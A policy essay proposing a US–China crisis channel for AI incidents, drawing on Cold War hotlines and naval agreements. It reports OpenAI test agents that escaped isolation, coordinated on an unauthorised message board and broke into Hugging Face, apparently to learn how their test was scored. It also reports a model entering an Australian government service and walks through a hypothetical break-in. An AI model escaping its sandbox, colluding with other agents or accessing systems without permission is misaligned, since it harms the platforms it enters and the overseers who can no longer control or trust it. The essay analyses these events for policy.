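The clearest example so far took place between American companies in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, using other software. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored.

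Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that an open-source Chinese model from the company Z.ai helped to contain the break-in. This suggests that the two countries' AI industries are not entirely separate.

No government had to decide that week whether another state had attacked it. If the platform had been Chinese, its staff would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from an American company. Their own records would not have shown whether the company had lost control of a test or was working for an intelligence agency.

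At least one incident has already crossed a border. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. According to EconoTimes, this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. The two cases are a small sample, from one company in one summer, but they suggest that the channel would deal more often with tests that reach outside systems than with AI in nuclear command systems.

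### What experts have proposed

Much of the expert discussion nevertheless concerns nuclear and military systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University take part in a US–China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Xiao's centre have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the proposals they published in September. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wants both countries to bar AI from deciding on the use of nuclear weapons, and to agree on what "meaningful human control" means so that they don't use the term for different practices.

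Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to say that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Xiao would start smaller, by having the relevant agencies name emergency contact points for AI. A fuller crisis mechanism could develop from these later. She describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to handle a crisis. A hotline between two senior officials would not close that gap, because neither would know what had happened inside the company involved.

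*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. The Washington–Moscow risk reduction centres support this, since daily paperwork has kept their staff in practice. But on the Defense Telephone Link, Chinese staff took test calls and did not call back about anything sensitive. Regular contact probably helps only if the routine messages resemble the urgent ones.

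EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that definitions should come first, because without shared criteria for when to give notice, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

### The case against

A warning detailed enough to be useful may reveal too much. If an American company reported how its agents had escaped, Chinese intelligence would learn what the agents could do and which safeguard had failed. The danger is greater if the safeguard has not yet been fixed. In the Hugging Face case, secrecy would have had little lasting benefit, because METR published the scale of the attack within weeks.

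But a first warning only needs to tell the platform's operators when the agents entered, from which addresses, and whether they have stopped. It need not explain how the agents escaped, just as the 1963 hotline worked without either government revealing its own ciphers. A detailed reply would in turn show Washington how much the Chinese defenders had seen, so the Chinese side should be free to acknowledge a warning without confirming any of it.

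A second objection is that the channel would make officials feel safer than they are. They might take silence on the line to mean that nothing had gone wrong, when an incident had simply gone unnoticed or unreported. OpenAI's test agents were supposed to be isolated, so a government relying on the company's description of its test would have been wrongly reassured. Leaders might also treat the channel as a substitute for preventing incidents. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that, without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up, the presidents' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

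The objection that a guilty government could use the line to stall is harder to answer. Jiang's hotline is meant to carry messages such as "still under investigation", which an intelligence service could send while it kept copying files. The receiver can ask for proof that the AI agents have been switched off, much as a navy would ask for ships to hold their positions. Switching them off would end the access that the sender was stalling to keep.

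AsiaOne reports that Carla Freeman questions how useful the existing military hotline is, because Chinese officials refused Austin's call in 2023 and wait for the leadership before they speak. This is a strong argument against relying on conversation, but a weaker one against a written notice that needs only a receipt. China already has some experience with notices, since it agreed with Russia in 2009 to announce missile launches.

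### Six choices for the negotiators

The negotiators must first decide what counts as an incident. Bessent's threshold, a national security event, requires someone to judge how serious an event is when the least is known about it. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents had the same weakness, and Brezhnev learned of the 1979 American false alarm from the press.

A short list of visible events would leave less room for judgement. It could include an AI system run from one country entering a network in the other without permission, disrupting power or hospitals there, or continuing to run after its operator has tried to stop it. Xiao's list is longer and includes unexpected behaviour by advanced models. Companies see such behaviour so often that recipients would soon stop taking urgent notices seriously. These cases fit better in the regular dialogue.

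**Who must report.** Chinese civilian vessels carried out the most dangerous manoeuvres against the USNS Impeccable in 2009, and the rules that the US and Chinese militaries agreed in 2014 would not have bound them. An AI channel that bound only officials would similarly leave out companies. Each government would have to require its companies to report listed events to it within a set time, perhaps an hour after discovering them.

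Bessent's phrase about each nation's own models should also be revised. It suits a company testing its own system, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it anywhere. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer might know nothing about it. Giving the duty to the country where the system is running would be more practical. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models among the subjects the two governments still have to settle.

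For the 2024 talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts and China sent mostly political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this to China treating the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the White House and the State Department treated them as risk management.

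According to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), Bessent leads for the United States this time. He is senior enough to reach a vice premier, and a line outside the defence ministries might survive the next suspension of military contacts. But he also runs the trade talks, and Xiao notes that he has floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If the truce collapsed, Beijing might stop answering the AI line too.

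Neither Bessent nor He can answer messages at all hours, so each government will have to choose an office to staff the channel. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry already has AI as a formal responsibility, while Washington divides the subject among several agencies. Whichever offices the governments choose, the duty officers need written permission to acknowledge a message, ask technical questions and say when the next message will come. China's hotlines with India show that Beijing can give such permission.

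Johnson's 1967 message about the USS Liberty gave Kosygin facts he could use, but it also said the American planes had a "sole purpose" that did not match their orders. The first message about an AI incident should therefore describe effects and actions and leave out motives. It could state that systems run by a company in California entered a named platform at a given time, that the company has stopped those it knows of, that nobody yet knows the cause, and that the next message will come at ten that night. A fixed form in both languages would save time and avoid arguments about tone.

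In 1967 Soviet ships could check Johnson's denial about the carriers. The nearest equivalent for an AI incident is to follow up with a list of network addresses and times that the platform's staff can compare with their own records. They can also check whether the traffic stopped when the company said it did. An account of the cause has to come later. METR needed about a month to publish its account of the Hugging Face attack, even though the company and the victim were both American.

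**How often to drill and review.** The 1980 naval review went ahead despite the Harlan County dispute, largely because its date was already set. The AI dialogue was planned for a particular month but no day was set, and the month passed without any announcement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could set dates.

Automatic messages could test the equipment every day, and unannounced drills every three months, some at weekends, would test the staff, using the checks that suit any hotline. Two reviews a year would be better than one, because AI agents' abilities are changing quickly and a list of incidents drawn up in January might be out of date by autumn.

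### Where the comparison breaks down

A destroyer's captain reports to an admiral, so the US Navy can quickly find out what its ship did. A company has no such duty to report to a foreign ministry, and it has reasons to wait. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Lawyers who expect a lawsuit will want to check every sentence before the company sends it, especially one that admits a foreign break-in. A reporting deadline would have to come with some protection, such as a rule that prosecutors cannot use the first notice against the company.

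When two ships nearly collide, both crews see it and can take photographs. After AI agents break into a computer system, each side has only its own computer records, which it could alter. The victim may not want to show its records to the government it suspects. Entries that match across both sides' records are still good evidence, because a forger would need to know what the other side had recorded. Matching entries can establish what the agents did, but not whether anyone told them to do it.

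The side reporting an AI incident may understand it no better than the side receiving the report. After the EP-3 collision, Beijing received five conflicting reports from Hainan, but officials there could at least question a surviving pilot. A company may have the full record of what its agents wrote and still be unable to explain why hundreds of them joined an attack, or to confirm that no other copies are running. An honest message would therefore offer little reassurance, so the receiver should be suspicious of one that sounds confident.

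Speed is a more basic problem. If 700 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take about three million actions in the twelve hours that the American embassy waited for a proper answer in 2001. Officials can't communicate fast enough to keep up with that. The line can still help them decide whether to retaliate, as long as both governments leave that decision to humans.

Rules agreed in advance have to cover the first minutes of an incident, as the 1972 ban on simulated attacks did at sea. Sisson's and Jiang's limits on automatic attacks would do this for AI incidents. Compliance would be harder to check than at sea, where a Soviet captain could see whether an American gun was pointing at him. Nobody outside a cyber command can see whether a human approved its last operation, so the two governments would mostly have to take each other's word.

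An AI system could also interfere with the channel, for example by imitating an official's voice on the telephone or delaying messages on a network it had broken into. A forged admission that Washington had lost control of its agents could do more harm than no message at all. The line therefore needs its own equipment, separate from the internet, and codes that the two embassies exchange by hand. The Institute for Security and Technology is developing CATALINK, a broadly similar backup system. The embassies can also carry messages themselves, as Pakistan's did in May 2025 when its generals could not get through to Delhi.

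In one respect, a channel for AI incidents has better prospects than the naval record suggests. China has often left calls about American patrols unanswered, partly because it wants the patrols to end. No American official claims that escaped test agents have a right to enter Chinese computers, so the two governments could agree that this should never happen. They have never agreed on that about surveillance flights. Deliberate spying in each other's networks is more like the patrols, and neither government is likely to discuss it on this channel.

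### A weekend break-in, step by step

Suppose an American company starts a test of 700 agents on a Friday evening in November. At 6 p.m. in California (10 a.m. Saturday in Beijing), the agents get out of their test environment and enter private parts of a Chinese platform where developers share models, looking for information about how the test is scored. The table shows the six steps in Beijing time, first under the rules above and then under only what the two governments had announced by early December 2026. All times are invented.

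| Step | With the rules | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Saturday 10:50: the platform's staff see the intruders. 11:30: the company sees the traffic, and at 11:50 it stops the test | The same |
| One side sends a message | 12:50: the company tells Washington. 13:20: a duty officer sends the first notice | The company's lawyers check the facts, and Washington hears at 02:00 on Sunday. Officials debate whether it is a national security event and write at 08:00 |
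| Someone answers | 13:30: a Chinese duty officer acknowledges it | Monday 09:00: an office in Beijing opens and finds the message |
| It reaches a person with authority | 14:15 | Monday 12:00 |
| That person believes it | 17:00: the platform's records match the addresses and the stopping time | Chinese investigators traced the intruders to the United States on Saturday night, so the message looks like an excuse |
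| That person acts on it | 18:00: Beijing decides not to respond until the next message, due at 22:00 | Beijing accused Washington in public on Sunday, and now has to defend the accusation |

Even with the rules, the first notice goes out 200 minutes after the break-in begins, and for 170 of those minutes the information has not left the company. Faster telephones would therefore save almost no time. Better monitoring of the test would save much more. It would also limit the damage, because at one action every ten seconds, the agents would take about 460,000 actions before the company stopped them.

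The fifth step is the least certain. Chinese officials already distrust American AI. Xiao writes that a national database in China reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the technology company Alibaba then banned Claude internally. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that an intelligence agency had invented the escaped test as a cover story. An early notice would help counter that suspicion, because a spy who has not yet been identified would rarely volunteer the addresses, while one who has been caught loses nothing by claiming an accident. The notice is therefore much more credible in the faster version, where Washington names the company before Chinese investigators have traced it, than in the slower one, where it writes afterwards.

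The notice could also turn out to be wrong. Suppose some of the agents had rented computers in another country and were still running there at three in the afternoon. If Washington had written that the incident was over, the Chinese side would see the traffic continue and conclude that Washington had lied, much as Kosygin did when Johnson passed on Israel's assurance that the firing in Syria had stopped. If Washington had written only that the company had stopped the agents it knew of, the Chinese duty officer could send back the new addresses and ask the company to deal with those too.

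The opposite case, in which agents from a Chinese company enter an American platform, would be harder for Beijing. Chinese officials would have to send the first message and admit a failure of their own rather than acknowledge someone else's. Under the system Freeman describes, a duty officer would probably wait for instructions from the leadership unless it had approved the form beforehand. Washington would then learn of the break-in from the American platform. Its most useful message would ask, as the US–Russian cyber link was designed to let it do, whether the addresses belong to a Chinese company and whether someone can stop the traffic. Beijing could have the agents switched off within the hour without stating whose they were.
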